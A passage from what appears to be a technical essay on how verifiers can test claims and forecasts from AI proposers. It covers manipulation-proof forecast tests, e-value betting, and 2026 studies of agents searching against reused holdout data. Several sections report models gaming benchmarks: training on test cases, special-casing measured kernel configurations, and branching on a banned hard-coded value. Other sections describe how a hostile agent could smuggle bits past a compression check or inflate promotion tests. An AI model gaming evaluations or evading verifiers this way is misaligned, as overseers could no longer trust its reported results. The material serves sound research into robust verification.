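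The prover must also not know the verifier's sample when it makes its claim. Suppose there are a million groups of patients, half the patients in each group are ill, and each group has a cutoff that perfectly separates the ill from the healthy. A verifier with 10,000 cases has patients from about 1% of the groups. A prover that had seen those cases could submit a model that uses the right cutoffs for those groups and calls everyone else healthy. It could truthfully certify that the lowest possible error rate is at least zero. The verifier would observe no errors, but the model would be wrong for nearly half of all patients.

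If the prover sends only one message, the verifier can prevent this by drawing its sample after the message arrives. A verifier that hides known cases among its questions can't wait until then, because it needs their labels in advance and must keep secret which cases they are until the prover has answered.

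## Theorems on testing forecasts of future experiments

The result of a future experiment needs no protection from leaks, because it does not exist when the proposer makes its prediction. The same is true of a sample drawn after the claim arrives.

The proposer may still be able to influence the experiment, or may choose one whose result is easy to guess. It may also write down many forecasts and show only the one that came true. If an AI gives a chemical reaction a 70% chance of working and the reaction fails, the forecast may still have been right, so the verifier needs a series of outcomes to judge such forecasts. But economists and computer scientists have proved that a proposer who knows nothing can pass many of the obvious tests.

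### Calibration without knowledge

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%, on about 80% of the days for which it was 80%, and so on. *Calibeating: beating forecasters at their own game* measures the error after t days as

$$K=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t}\big(c_s-\bar a(c_s)\big)^2,$$

where c_s is the forecast for day s and ā(c_s) is the frequency of rain on all days with that same forecast. Someone who knows the true probabilities will have a K near zero in the long run. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can guarantee this without knowing anything about the weather, whatever the weather turns out to be.

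The forecaster has to randomize. Suppose its forecasts follow a fixed rule, and it rains on exactly the days when the forecast is below 50%. The rain frequency is then 100% for every forecast below 50% and zero for every other forecast, so K is at least 0.25 however long the series. A forecaster that chooses at random between nearby forecasts avoids this problem, because the weather can't depend on a random choice the forecaster makes at the last moment. Foster and Vohra's method sets the odds of each choice so that the errors average out over time.

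### Sandroni's theorem

A stricter test does not solve the problem. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, considers every test that gives a verdict after a fixed number of outcomes and that someone reporting the true probabilities has at least a 1 − ε chance (say, 95%) of passing, whatever those probabilities are. For each such test, an ignorant proposer can randomize its forecasts so that it has at least the same chance of passing on every possible sequence of outcomes.

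The proof treats the test as a game between the proposer and Nature:

1. Nature chooses a sequence of outcomes. The proposer chooses a theory, which gives a probability for each outcome in light of the earlier ones. The proposer wins if the theory passes the test.
2. Suppose Nature has to reveal its strategy first. Nature may randomize, so its strategy is a probability distribution P over sequences. The proposer can reply with P itself. That theory is now true, so it passes with probability at least 1 − ε.
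3. The proposer therefore has a good reply to every strategy of Nature.
4. By the minimax theorem, a player in such a game who may randomize loses nothing by moving first. So the proposer has a single random choice of theory that wins with probability at least 1 − ε, or as close to it as the proposer likes, against every strategy of Nature.
5. One of Nature's strategies is to produce the sequence that actually occurs. The proposer's random choice works against that one too.

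Step 2 uses the verifier's promise to pass the truth. Step 4 needs the fixed deadline, which ensures that a small change in Nature's strategy only slightly changes the chance of passing. In *Can theories be tested?*, Chung, Lui and Pass describe forecast tests with the terms used for interactive proofs, completeness and soundness. In those terms, Sandroni proved that a test with a deadline can't be sound if it is complete for every possible process.

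In the simplest example, an urn contains balls of 20 colors in unknown proportions, and the verifier will draw one ball. The verifier asks the proposer to name a color that is not in the urn, and rejects the proposer if that color comes up. A proposer who has seen the urn can name the rarest color, which comes up at most 5% of the time, but one who hasn't seen it can name a color at random and fail exactly 5% of the time, whatever the urn contains.

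### Longer records and riskier theories

The verifier might ask for a complete theory in advance, to check what the proposer would have predicted after outcomes that never happened. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, prove that this does not help within any fixed number of periods, because the proposer can choose a theory at random in a way that makes it likely to survive that long. In *A nonmanipulable test* (2009), they construct a test that no random choice of theory can pass on every infinite sequence, but the test has no deadline for rejecting a theory. Even with unlimited data, the proposer can take any one probability distribution over sequences and arrange to pass on nearly all sequences, as measured by that distribution.

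Keeping the test secret helps somewhat. The minimax argument still applies if the verifier picks its test at random and the proposer knows the odds, but if the proposer can't predict how the verifier will choose, no strategy protects it against every test. Olszewski and Sandroni give an example with two yes-or-no outcomes and tests that pass the truth at least 3/8 of the time. Whatever strategy an ignorant proposer uses, there is a test the proposer passes no more than 1/4 of the time in the worst case.

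Popper required a scientific theory to rule something out. *Falsifiability* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) turns this requirement into a contract. The verifier pays a small reward for any theory that always rules out some future sequence of events, and imposes a large penalty if an excluded sequence occurs. An ignorant proposer can still profit. Suppose the outcomes are yes or no, and the proposer divides them into blocks of 10, 11, 12 and so on. For each block, it picks one sequence at random and declares it impossible. The chance of a match is 1 in 1,024 for the first block and 1 in 2,048 for the second, and the chance that any block ever matches is about 0.2%. If the penalty makes even this risk too high, the proposer can start with longer blocks.

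Olszewski and Sandroni also prove that no contract that only pays for success can both attract experts and deter ignorant proposers, at least if payments in the distant future are small. Some contracts that penalize failure can do both. In their example about the colors of swans, the verifier pays the proposer a small sum at the start and imposes a penalty if a long run of white swans ends with one of another color. The run must be long enough that this outcome is very unlikely under the proposer's own theory, so an expert expects to gain. An ignorant proposer can't rule out that the run will end at a point where most of the theories it might have announced would lead to a penalty. But this deters only a proposer that judges a contract by its worst possible outcome, since the penalty may be very unlikely in practice.

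Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) argue that Popper's requirement regains its power to identify worthless theories if the informed expert can acquire additional information.

### Tests that are expensive to game

The minimax theorem shows that a winning strategy exists, but finding it may take too much computation. Fortnow and Vohra (2006) prove in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* that for any limit on the proposer's computing time, a verifier with somewhat more time can run a test that the proposer can't pass without knowledge. This result is of little use against an AI with more computing power than its verifier.

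Another of their tests takes little computation to run but is hard for an ignorant proposer to pass. It treats the outcomes as a number that may be followed by its prime factors. The proposer fails only if the correct factors appear and it gave them a probability below ε once the number was known. A proposer who knows the true probabilities rarely fails, because an event with a probability below ε rarely happens. An ignorant proposer must give the correct factors of every number a substantial probability, in case they appear. Anyone could then use its forecasts to factor large numbers, which nobody knows how to do efficiently on an ordinary computer. Fortnow and Vohra strengthen the result with an interactive proof, so that an ignorant proposer would have to be able to solve any problem in PSPACE, a class that probably contains much harder problems than factoring.

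These theorems show that some tests resist gaming, but real experiments seldom produce the factors of large numbers. *Expressible inspections* (2013) points out that researchers have found efficient ways to pass calibration tests without knowledge.

### Rival forecasters

In *Comparative Testing of Experts*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) prove that a simple test can identify which of two experts is informed. The test reaches any desired degree of certainty by a fixed date and uses only the forecasts the experts actually made. The verifier starts with even odds on the two experts and, after each outcome, raises the odds on whichever expert gave it a higher probability.

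The second expert matters because of step 2 in Sandroni's proof. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a treatment works in 30% or 70% of patients. An ignorant proposer can announce the average of these two theories. The average is a true description of the whole process, including the coin toss, so a test that passes the truth must pass it. If the coin selects 70%, a second expert who knows this will forecast 70% from the start, while the ignorant proposer starts at 50% and has to learn from the results.

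In *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, Feinberg and Stewart (2008) check each expert's calibration separately for each combination of forecasts. With two experts, for example, the verifier looks at how often the event happened when one said 30% and the other said 70%. An informed expert is sure to pass this test whatever the others do.

As in refereed learning, the verifier must assume that at least one of the two forecasters is informed. If neither is, comparing them can show only which of two poor forecasters is better.

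### Limiting the theories

Sandroni's argument also fails if the verifier can exclude some theories from the start. Step 2 requires that when Nature mixes two permitted theories, the mixture is permitted too. Otherwise the proposer may have no reply that is sure to do well.

This is why the theorem doesn't undermine ordinary tests on independent cases. Suppose the verifier knows that every trial has the same chance of success, independently of the others, and the proposer claims to know that chance. The verifier runs 10,000 trials and accepts the claim if it is within 1.36 percentage points of the observed rate. By Hoeffding's inequality, a true claim passes at least 95% of the time. No claim is close to more than one of the 11 possibilities 0%, 10%, 20%, ..., 100%. So however an ignorant proposer randomizes, there is at least one of these possibilities that its claim will be close to at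 most 1/11 of the time. If that possibility is the truth, the proposer passes at most about 14% of the time. A mixture of 30% and 70% would not help the proposer, because the observed rate would be near one or the other, not near 50%.

Weaker restrictions give weaker results. If the verifier knows only that the order of the outcomes doesn't matter, mixtures are permitted again, and Olszewski and Sandroni show that an ignorant proposer can delay rejection for as long as it likes. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, construct a test for such processes that the proposer can't game, which is consistent with the earlier result if the test has no fixed deadline. Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, let the proposer set a deadline by which it will have learned enough to make a sharp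 prediction about future frequencies. The verifier then tests that prediction.

Olszewski and Sandroni also describe a very broad set of theories that a verifier can test by a fixed date, excluding only those that stay close to a fair coin. The verifier passes a theory if it gave the observed sequence at least K times the probability that a fair coin would give it. If the outcomes do come from a fair coin, no theory can pass with probability above 1/K, because the ratio of the two probabilities averages 1 over all sequences. A proposer that truthfully says the outcomes are unpredictable will also fail. *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009) gives the verifier its own prior beliefs and a likelihood test. The test rejects informed experts when the verifier least needs them, because it would quickly have learned the true probabilities anyway.

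### Betting against a null

The comparison with a fair coin means the proposer now has to show that the theory predicts better than a stated alternative, the null hypothesis, not that it is true. One way to measure this is to let the proposer bet against the null.

Suppose an experiment succeeds 70% of the time under a theory and 50% of the time under the null. The theory's proposer starts with one dollar. Each success multiplies the proposer's money by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and each failure multiplies it by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If the null is true, the average multiplier is 0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1, so the proposer can't expect to gain. The proposer's money at any point is an e-value, which *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) defines as a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if the null is true. Larger values are stronger evidence against the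 null.

If the theory is true, the logarithm of the money grows on average by

$$0.7\ln 1.4+0.3\ln 0.6\approx 0.0823$$

per trial. At that rate, one dollar becomes 20 after ln 20 / 0.0823, or about 36 trials. Results vary a good deal, and roughly one series in ten would take more than twice as long.

The table gives the same calculation for other cases, always against a null of 50%.

| True success rate | Rate the proposer forecasts | Trials to reach 20 to 1 at the expected rate |
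|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 36 |
| 60% | 60% | 149 |
| 60% | 70% | Never, because the money slowly shrinks |
| 90% | 70% | 12 |

A proposer that exaggerates a 60% effect to 70% loses, even though the effect is real and an honest forecast would have won. A proposer that forecasts 70% wins faster when the true rate is 90%, and the forecast is badly wrong, than when the true rate is 70%. Winning is therefore evidence that the null is false, but not that the theory's number is right.

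### Stopping at any time

Let E_t be the proposer's money after t trials. Ville's inequality, named after the mathematician Jean Ville, says that if the null is true, then

$$\Pr\left(E_t\ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\ \text{for some } t\right)\le\alpha.$$

To see why, suppose the proposer stops as soon as it has $20. Stopping can't turn a fair game into a profitable one, so its average final amount is still at most $1. If it reaches $20 with probability p, that average is at least 20p dollars, so p is at most 5%.

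The bound holds at every point in an endless series of trials, so the verifier can check the evidence after each trial and stop at any time. It can reject the null the first time the evidence reaches 20 to 1, give up when the money runs out, or add trials if the evidence has only reached 15 to 1. An ordinary p-value does not allow this, because a verifier that recalculated it after every trial and stopped only when it fell below 0.05 would be certain to reject a true null eventually.

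The proposer can also change its forecast before each trial, using all the earlier results, because each bet is fair under the null whatever came before. Adaptive claims can ruin a holdout, but they do no harm here because each one is tested on a new outcome. The trials need not be independent or even alike, because the null only has to give a probability for the next outcome given everything that has happened so far. A verifier can therefore multiply the results of different experiments into one total, as POPPER, an AI system that tests hypotheses, does with e-values.

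*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) uses the 70% example in simulations of a proposer that earns rewards as its evidence grows. When the proposer discounted rewards by 0.5% per trial, a fixed bet earned at least 98% of what the best possible strategy would have earned. When the discount was 10% per trial and most of the reward was reserved for strong evidence, the bet that makes evidence grow fastest on average earned only 63% of the best possible amount. The verifier had the same protection against a false claim in both cases, because that protection doesn't depend on how well the proposer bets.

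### What the proposer gains and what it pays

A test that accepts false claims 5% of the time can make false claims profitable, even though that error rate may be low enough for a single claim. In an example from Bates and colleagues, a company pays $10 million for a drug trial that an ineffective drug passes 5% of the time. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective loses $5 million on average by running the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, it gains $40 million on average. If companies test 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, and effective drugs pass 80% of the time, 56% of approved drugs will be ineffective.

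Let C be the cost of a trial, R the profit from approval, and α the chance that a useless product passes. The expected profit from a useless product is αR − C, so the trial deters the company only if

$$\alpha\le\frac{C}{R}.$$

For a $10 million trial and a $1 billion profit, α can be at most 1%. More generally, Bates and colleagues prove that a reward that depends on the evidence deters every proposer with a useless product exactly when the reward divided by the trial's cost C is an e-value.

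Bates and colleagues apply this to simplified versions of the US Food and Drug Administration's rules, assuming that the trials cost $50 million. If the agency requires two successful trials, a placebo passes 0.0625% of the time. A company that would earn $10 billion from approval then loses $44 million on average by submitting a placebo, while one that would earn $100 billion gains about $13 million. If one success in two trials were enough, a placebo would pass 4.94% of the time, and the company with $10 billion at stake would gain $444 million on average. They say that the one-success rule is looser than the agency's usual practice.

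Chugg and colleagues extend the theory to proposers that can stop a trial at any time. If the verifier pays only at the end, the reward divided by C must be an e-value at every possible stopping time. The verifier can also pay in stages. By Ville's inequality, a proposer with a useless product reaches evidence of 20 to 1 at most 5% of the time, so promising it $100 million at that point costs the verifier at most $5 million on average. With an entry fee of $10 million, the verifier could promise another $250 million at 50 to 1. It can't pay in proportion to the highest value the evidence reaches, because even a useless product may have a lucky run. One safe formula takes the square root of the peak and subtracts 1, so a peak of 100 to 1 pays nine times the fee.

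A stricter level does not necessarily require many more trials. In the 70% example, the evidence reaches 100 to 1 after about 56 trials at the expected rate, and 10,000 to 1 after about 112. Requiring 10,000 to 1 would deter a proposer that pays $100 per attempt and gains $1 million from an acceptance.

Deterrence works only if the proposer itself bears the cost. If a developer pays for the experiments and rewards its AI in training for each accepted claim, the AI loses nothing by submitting, so false claims are worth submitting at any significance level above zero. The developer could subtract some reward for each submission. For a test at the 5% level, it would have to subtract at least 5% of the reward for acceptance. Bates and colleagues show that deterrence also works on proposers that dislike risk, but their proof does not cover proposers that prefer a small chance of a large gain.

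The rule also assumes that the proposer knows whether its claim is true. If the profit is only five times the cost, the rule allows a level of 20%, on the grounds that companies with useless drugs won't run a trial. But an AI that believes a false claim will still submit it, and may pass one time in five. The verifier should therefore treat C/R as an upper limit, and use a lower level if it can't tolerate that many errors.

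### The experiment, the null and the record

The verifier should set the null, since a null that is easy to beat makes the test worthless. If the proposer could set the null at 30% for an experiment that is really a fair coin toss, it could forecast 50% and reach odds of 20 to 1 against the null after about 34 trials. A better null is the best forecast available without the proposer's theory. The verifier must also announce the test's level in advance, because the proposer uses it to decide whether to submit. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) uses the same order of moves.

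There are reasons both for and against letting the proposer choose the experiment. The proposer knows best where its theory disagrees with the null, and a large disagreement gives a quick result. But it may also know of experiments where the null fails for reasons unrelated to the theory. The verifier could ask for a list of experiments with a forecast for each, remove those that would not distinguish the theory from its rivals, and choose among the rest at random. Someone other than the proposer should run the chosen experiments, since Bates and colleagues assume that the proposer cannot secretly affect the outcome.

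The proposer must record each forecast before anyone could know the outcome. In *Falsifiability*, Olszewski and Sandroni require the proposer to state the whole theory before the first observation and allow no revisions. Betting allows revisions, but only before the trial they concern. CASP, a contest in which research groups predict the shapes of proteins, needs a similar deadline. If the laboratory already has the result but has not published it, the verifier must prevent leaks, as with a holdout.

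A time-stamped hash proves that a forecast existed by a certain date, but not that it was the only one. For ten yes-or-no outcomes, an AI could record hashes of all 1,024 possible forecasts and later reveal the one that was right. That forecast alone would have an e-value of 1,024 against a null of ten fair coin tosses. The verifier should therefore require the AI to register every forecast under its name and should average their e-values, since an average of e-values is itself an e-value. The other 1,023 forecasts each have an e-value of zero, so the average is 1, which is no evidence against the null.

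## Controlled experiments with AI agents that search against held-out data

Because running a new experiment for every claim is expensive, developers of AI agents more often keep one set of test cases and let the agent consult it after each change, sometimes hundreds of times. In the worst case, this soon makes the scores worthless, as the random-label attack does with a thousand exact scores. But an agent working only to improve a model isn't running that attack. Three studies from 2026 measured what such agents do in practice, and their results differ widely.

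In all three studies, the agent got feedback during its search from test cases that the researchers reused in every round. After the search, the researchers scored the result on a final test that the agent had never queried.

### Passing a strategy through a short prompt

Machine-learning researchers have reused the same benchmarks for years with less overfitting than the theorems allow. Bertran and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that successful strategies are simple. A researcher may see thousands of scores, but the resulting method is often a short list of familiar choices, such as a type of network, an optimizer and a learning rate. If someone else could rebuild the model from a short description, the rebuilt model depends on the holdout only through that description. There are few short descriptions, so the union bound over all of them is manageable.

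This is hard to test on people, who can't forget the scores they have seen. Researchers can restart an AI agent with an empty memory, however. Bertran and colleagues used three agents in sequence, all of them instances of Claude Opus, a model made by Anthropic:

1. The explorer edits a training program, trains a model, sees its score on the reused holdout, and repeats this for up to several hundred rounds.
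2. The compressor reads the explorer's records and describes the strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).
3. The reproducer gets only the description and the training data. It writes its own program and trains a model without access to the holdout, the explorer's code or any scores.

Before the reproducer started, other agents checked the description for missing details. The eight tasks included classifying census records, film reviews and photographs, predicting text, and generating images. The reused holdout had 5,000 to 50,000 cases for most tasks, and the final test was the same size.

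On all eight tasks, the explorer's scores on the two samples stayed close. Whenever the explorer reached a new best score, the other agents tried to reproduce it. With 32 tokens, they came within 5% of the explorer's score at 38 of these 41 checkpoints, and with 64 tokens the total was the same. The three failures were on photograph tasks, two on ImageNet and one on CIFAR-10, where the description had left out important details.

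One of the explorer's strategies was a recipe for a language model with about 30 non-default settings. The researchers shortened its description in steps from 64 tokens to 4 and gave each version to five reproducers. Performance stayed steady down to 16 tokens but dropped sharply at 8, when the description no longer included the batch size and two network settings. On six tasks, the researchers also tried an empty description, and the reproducers then did about as well as the explorer's first model but worse than its later ones. So the short descriptions passed on what the explorer had learned.

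The 5% tolerance is generous. If the explorer's model is right 94% of the time, a model that is right 90% of the time counts as a successful reproduction, though it makes two-thirds more errors. The formal guarantee is also weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a holdout of 5,000 cases, the union bound over every possible 32-token message gives a margin of about 20 percentage points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that this is loose, because most of those messages are nonsense that no compressor would write. A better bound would weight each message by its probability under a language model chosen in advance, but they don't settle how to choose that model. Even then, the guarantee would apply only to the reproducer's model, so a verifier who wants it should accept that model instead of the explorer's.

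### One-bit feedback

In a second experiment, the explorer learned only whether each new model had beaten the previous best. The researchers ran it three times per task with this one-bit feedback and three times with exact scores. On the final test, the explorers with one-bit feedback did as well as those with exact scores, or slightly better, on all eight tasks. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the agents were mostly choosing between strategies whose effects were large enough to detect from a single bit.

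The margin of error comes from counting transcripts. The first model always counts as an improvement because there is nothing to beat. If the verifier allows T submissions, the transcripts that end in the j-th improvement therefore differ only in the positions of the other improvements, and there are at most N_j of them:

$$N_j=\binom{T-1}{j-1},\qquad \varepsilon_j=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}}.$$

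Here ε_j is the margin for the j-th improved model, n is the number of cases, and δ_j is that model's share of the total failure probability. With T = 50, there is one possible transcript for the first model and about 14 million for the seventh. The margin only doubles because this count, N_j, appears inside a logarithm. The verifier must fix the number of submissions and the maximum number of improvements in advance, because choosing them after seeing the transcript would invalidate the count.

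For the five classification tasks, Bertran and colleagues used a tighter bound for right-or-wrong answers, which nearly halves the margin when accuracy is around 94%. The table shows the results for the last model in each search.

| Task | Cases in the reused holdout | Accuracy on them | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 50,000 | 81.9% | 1.2 |
| Synthetic gene data | 20,000 | 74.9% | 2.1 |
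| Film reviews | 20,000 | 94.3% | 1.0 |
| ImageNet | 25,000 | 66.0% | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 93.9% | 2.5 |

Accuracy on the final test differed from accuracy on the reused holdout by at most 1.9 points, and the difference was within the margin on all five tasks. The margins were also small enough to distinguish the best models from earlier ones, so a verifier could conclude that the agent had made real progress.

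Both experiments assume that the agent knew nothing about the holdout beforehand. Most of the datasets are public, and Claude may have seen parts of them in training. Bertran and colleagues point out that the explorers needed many rounds to reach their best models and that reproducers did badly with very short descriptions, neither of which suggests memorized answers. But they concede that this evidence doesn't fully resolve the problem, and they recommend repeating the test with data collected after the model's training ended.

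### Agents instructed to overfit

If an explorer's gains come from peculiarities of the holdout, a reproducer that has never seen the holdout should lose them. To check this, Bertran and colleagues gave explorers the labeled holdout cases and told them to maximize their score on these "at all costs". On some tasks they also shrank the holdout (from 5,000 cases to 200 for CIFAR-10) or added wrong labels. The explorers soon began to train on the holdout. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the holdout score was more than 10% better than the final test score.

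The reproducers now received 128 tokens. They failed to come within 5% of the explorer's holdout score at all 38 of those checkpoints, and at 6 of the other 64. Some of these six may not have been false alarms, since the study counted a score inflated by 8% as honest. The 102 checkpoints came from far fewer searches, so they provide less evidence than 102 independent tests would. Where overfitting is rare, most alarms could be false. In the first experiment, three of 41 checkpoints failed the same 5% criterion, although the researchers found no overfitting there.

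Training directly on test cases is a crude form of overfitting, and a hostile agent that wrote its own description could do better. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a message of 128 tokens can carry about 2,100 bits. The random-label attack needs only about a thousand bits, one for each random program it combines. The explorer could put those bits in the description, and an obedient reproducer could use them to rebuild the vote and match the inflated score. A person reading the description would probably notice that it wasn't an ordinary training recipe. A verifier who relied only on the message length would have to use the margin that covers all possible messages, which is 39 points for 5,000 cases.

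### Certifying every accepted change

The one-bit procedure gives a margin for each new best model, but it accepts any model that beats the previous best by even one lucky case. Some accepted changes may therefore make the model worse. This matters for an agent that repeatedly modifies itself, because each accepted change becomes the starting point for the next. In response, *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure called REUSE, which limits the probability of accepting even one change during the whole run that isn't a true improvement.

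They list Bertran and colleagues' work among earlier methods whose guarantees require each candidate to be independent of the test data. That is inaccurate for the one-bit bound, which, like REUSE, allows for adaptive candidates by counting transcripts. The one-bit bound applies to the accuracy of each model, while REUSE bounds the chance of accepting a false improvement.

In each round of REUSE, the proposer submits K candidates, and the verifier compares each with the current system on the same n cases. It counts only the cases where the two disagree. A candidate that is no better than the current system has at most an even chance of winning each of these, so the verifier can compute a p-value as if it were counting heads in coin tosses. If any candidates pass, the verifier promotes the one with the largest gain and reports its choice to the proposer. Otherwise it reports only that none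 passed.

To pass, a candidate needs a smaller p-value as the run goes on. In round t, after p promotions, the error probability allowed for each comparison is

$$\delta_{t,p}=\frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)}\cdot\frac{1}{\binom{t-1}{p}K^{p+1}},$$

where α is the total error probability for the run, for example 5%. The binomial coefficient counts the possible choices of rounds for the earlier promotions. K^p counts which candidate could have won each of them, and one more factor of K covers the candidates in the current round. As in transcript counting, the union bound covers every possible history. The terms in t and p divide α among rounds and numbers of promotions in such a way that the total never exceeds α, however long the run lasts.

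The verifier can use half of δ for the test and half for a lower bound on the size of the improvement. Adding up these lower bounds gives a certified minimum for the total improvement since the start, and the verifier withholds it from the proposer during the search.

Suppose there are 2,000 cases and eight candidates per round, and a candidate disagrees with the current system on 200 cases. In the first round, it must win 123 of the 200 to pass at a total level of 5%. In round 100, after three promotions, it must win 157, so the required gain in measured accuracy rises from 2.3 to 5.7 percentage points.

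Sun and colleagues prove that a similar increase is unavoidable for a natural class of threshold rules. Their proof uses an attack in which the proposer sees only promotion decisions. The proposer gives each candidate a small real improvement and a random change that makes no difference on average. It adjusts the size of the improvement so that the candidate passes only if the random change happens to raise its holdout score. After many promotions, the proposer has collected many changes that raise the holdout score by chance. It combines them into a candidate that is no better than the current system but scores well enough to pass if the threshold has risen too slowly. The attack uses graded scores, so the proof doesn't establish the same limit for tests where every answer is either right or wrong.

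### REUSE on a forest dataset

Sun and colleagues tried REUSE on one task, predicting from 54 attributes whether a patch of land has a particular type of forest cover. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes to a conventional classifier in each of 200 rounds. The researchers ran each method 30 times with 2,000 reused cases and 30 times with 10,000. They called a promotion false if it did not improve accuracy on 50,000 separate cases. These are some of the results for 2,000 cases:

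| Rule for accepting a change | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs | True gain, in points | Overstatement of the gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of eight, if better than the current system | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 | 0.43 |
| Separate test at the 5% level for each candidate | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 | 0.31 |
| 5% divided equally among 1,600 comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 | 0.21 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 | 0.05 |

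About 19% of promotions under the best-of-eight rule were false. With 10,000 cases, that rule still made 71 false promotions and REUSE made none. Both gained 7.19 points.

The false promotions did little damage here. The best-of-eight rule produced as good a final classifier as REUSE, and its reported gain was less than half a point too high. Many of its false promotions must have been nearly neutral changes, and the final test may have misclassified some of them, since even 50,000 cases leave some sampling error. REUSE is more useful to a verifier who needs every accepted step to be an improvement than to one who only wants a good final system.

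The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the statistical test. Only REUSE withheld the holdout scores from the proposer, and only REUSE let it work from drafts it had already improved on separate development data. From round 20 onward, the REUSE test was stricter than the equal division of 5%, yet REUSE gained three times as much. The drafts probably explain a good part of the difference, because they let the proposer submit fewer and larger changes. Each REUSE promotion added about 2.2 points on average, compared with 0.5 under the best-of-eight rule. It is unknown whether a more capable agent would make similar progress under REUSE on a task such as programming.

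### Programs that recognize the test

In both of these studies, the reused cases and the final test came from the same distribution. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, deliberately made the final test different from the reused cases. Claude Opus 4.7, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote kernels (small programs that run on a graphics processor). In each of 22 tasks from scientific computing and cryptography, the models had to make a starting program faster on about three configurations, such as three input sizes, while keeping its results correct.

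After every round, the model received its program's speed and correctness on each configuration. A simple loop kept the new program if its overall score was higher. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego ran the surviving program on a hidden configuration, which might differ in input size, prime number or data distribution. The task descriptions required programs to work for any configuration.

In 53 of 65 searches, the final program was at least 5% faster than the starting program on the measured configurations. Sixteen of these 53 programs (30%) failed on the hidden configuration: they were less than 5% faster, slower than the starting program, or incorrect. Nobody had told the models to game the score. The study used one type of chip and ran one search for each combination of model and task, so Gallego offers the 30% as evidence that the problem exists rather than as a precise rate.

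Nine of the failures were programs tuned only for the measured configurations. Most of them checked which configuration they were running and used a fast method for the measured ones and a slow one for the rest. In one task, every measured configuration had a parameter d equal to 2. Claude's program had a special path for that value and ran 8.1 times as fast as the starting program, but it was 10% slower on the hidden configuration, where d was 3. Another of Claude's programs had no such check. It used a rewritten subroutine three times per thread on the measured configurations and 15 times on the hidden one, where it overloaded the processor's registers. This program was twice as fast as the original in the search but about three times slower on the hidden configuration.

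Two programs gave wrong results on the hidden configuration because they had errors in code that no measured configuration used. One of these programs, by Gemini, had been 36.5 times as fast as the original during the search. Its error was a slightly wrong constant in the arithmetic for a different prime.

In three other failures, the program's general strategy suited the measured data too closely. For example, Gemini wrote a program that was 6.9 times as fast when values were evenly spread, but only 2% faster when a few values dominated. The last two of the 16 failures involved no gaming, because the starting program already ran close to the hardware's limit on the hidden configuration, which left little room for improvement.

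The 16 failures don't include a fourth way of gaming the test, because the programs that used it passed. Three task descriptions disclosed the hidden configuration by mistake, and four winning programs contained a special code path for it. Their speed on the final test showed only that the model had used the description, so the 30% figure understates how often models tailored programs to the test.

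The AI model Claude Fable 5 assigned the causes, and Gallego reviewed them. A second AI grader that had not seen the first grades agreed on the exact cause in 15 of 21 cases, and on whether there was any gaming in 18 of the 21. The measured speeds don't depend on these judgments.

Forbidding the behavior did not prevent it. The description of the task with the parameter d prohibited hard-coding such values. Claude's program complied by reading d at runtime, but then chose its method based on the value.

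### What hiding the test can achieve

To find out whether the disclosures had caused the special paths, Gallego repeated the three affected tasks with all three models, once with the disclosure and once without. Four of the nine programs written with the disclosure had a path for the hidden configuration, and none of those four model and task combinations produced one without it. About as many programs passed the final test with the disclosure (seven) as without it (eight).

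GPT-5.5 seems to have passed one task, speeding up the encryption method Kyber, because of the disclosure. Its program was 2.3 times as fast as the original on the hidden configuration when the description disclosed that configuration, but about a third slower than the original without the disclosure. But the other two models failed the same task with the disclosure and passed without it. With only one run in each condition, these differences may be due to chance. The experiment is good evidence that disclosure leads models to write special paths, but much weaker evidence about how often this changes the result.

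One program had a code path for the hidden configuration even after the redaction. The configuration used a standard 256-bit output, and GPT-5.5 had written a path for each of several common sizes. All of these paths were fast, so the program passed legitimately. But a less thorough program could also have passed by guessing that the test used a common size, and keeping the test secret can't prevent that.

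Gallego also proved how much a program can inflate its score if it can recognize the cases. Suppose the verifier draws N cases at random and there are m equally common kinds of case. The proposer arranges the kinds in pairs. For each pair, it submits a program that does well on one kind and badly on the other, and learns from one bit whether that program beat a neutral one. This tells it which of the two kinds is more frequent in the sample. Its final program does well on the more frequent kind in every pair and badly on the other. The gains and losses cancel on the full distribution, so the true score is the same as the neutral program's. The measured score is higher, on average, by at least

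$$\frac{\sigma}{8}\sqrt{\frac{m}{N}},$$

where σ is the amount by which a program can raise or lower its score on a case, and N is at least 4m. With 48 cases, 12 kinds and σ = 50 on a 100-point scale, six bits of feedback guarantee an average inflation of 3 points. In simulations it was 14.

The transcript-counting bound has the same form apart from constants. For ten rounds of one-bit feedback, it requires about 530 randomly drawn configurations to ensure with 95% confidence that the score is inflated by at most 10 points. For the detailed feedback that the models received, it requires about 67,000. The kernel tasks had three configurations, so their scores during the search could not certify anything.

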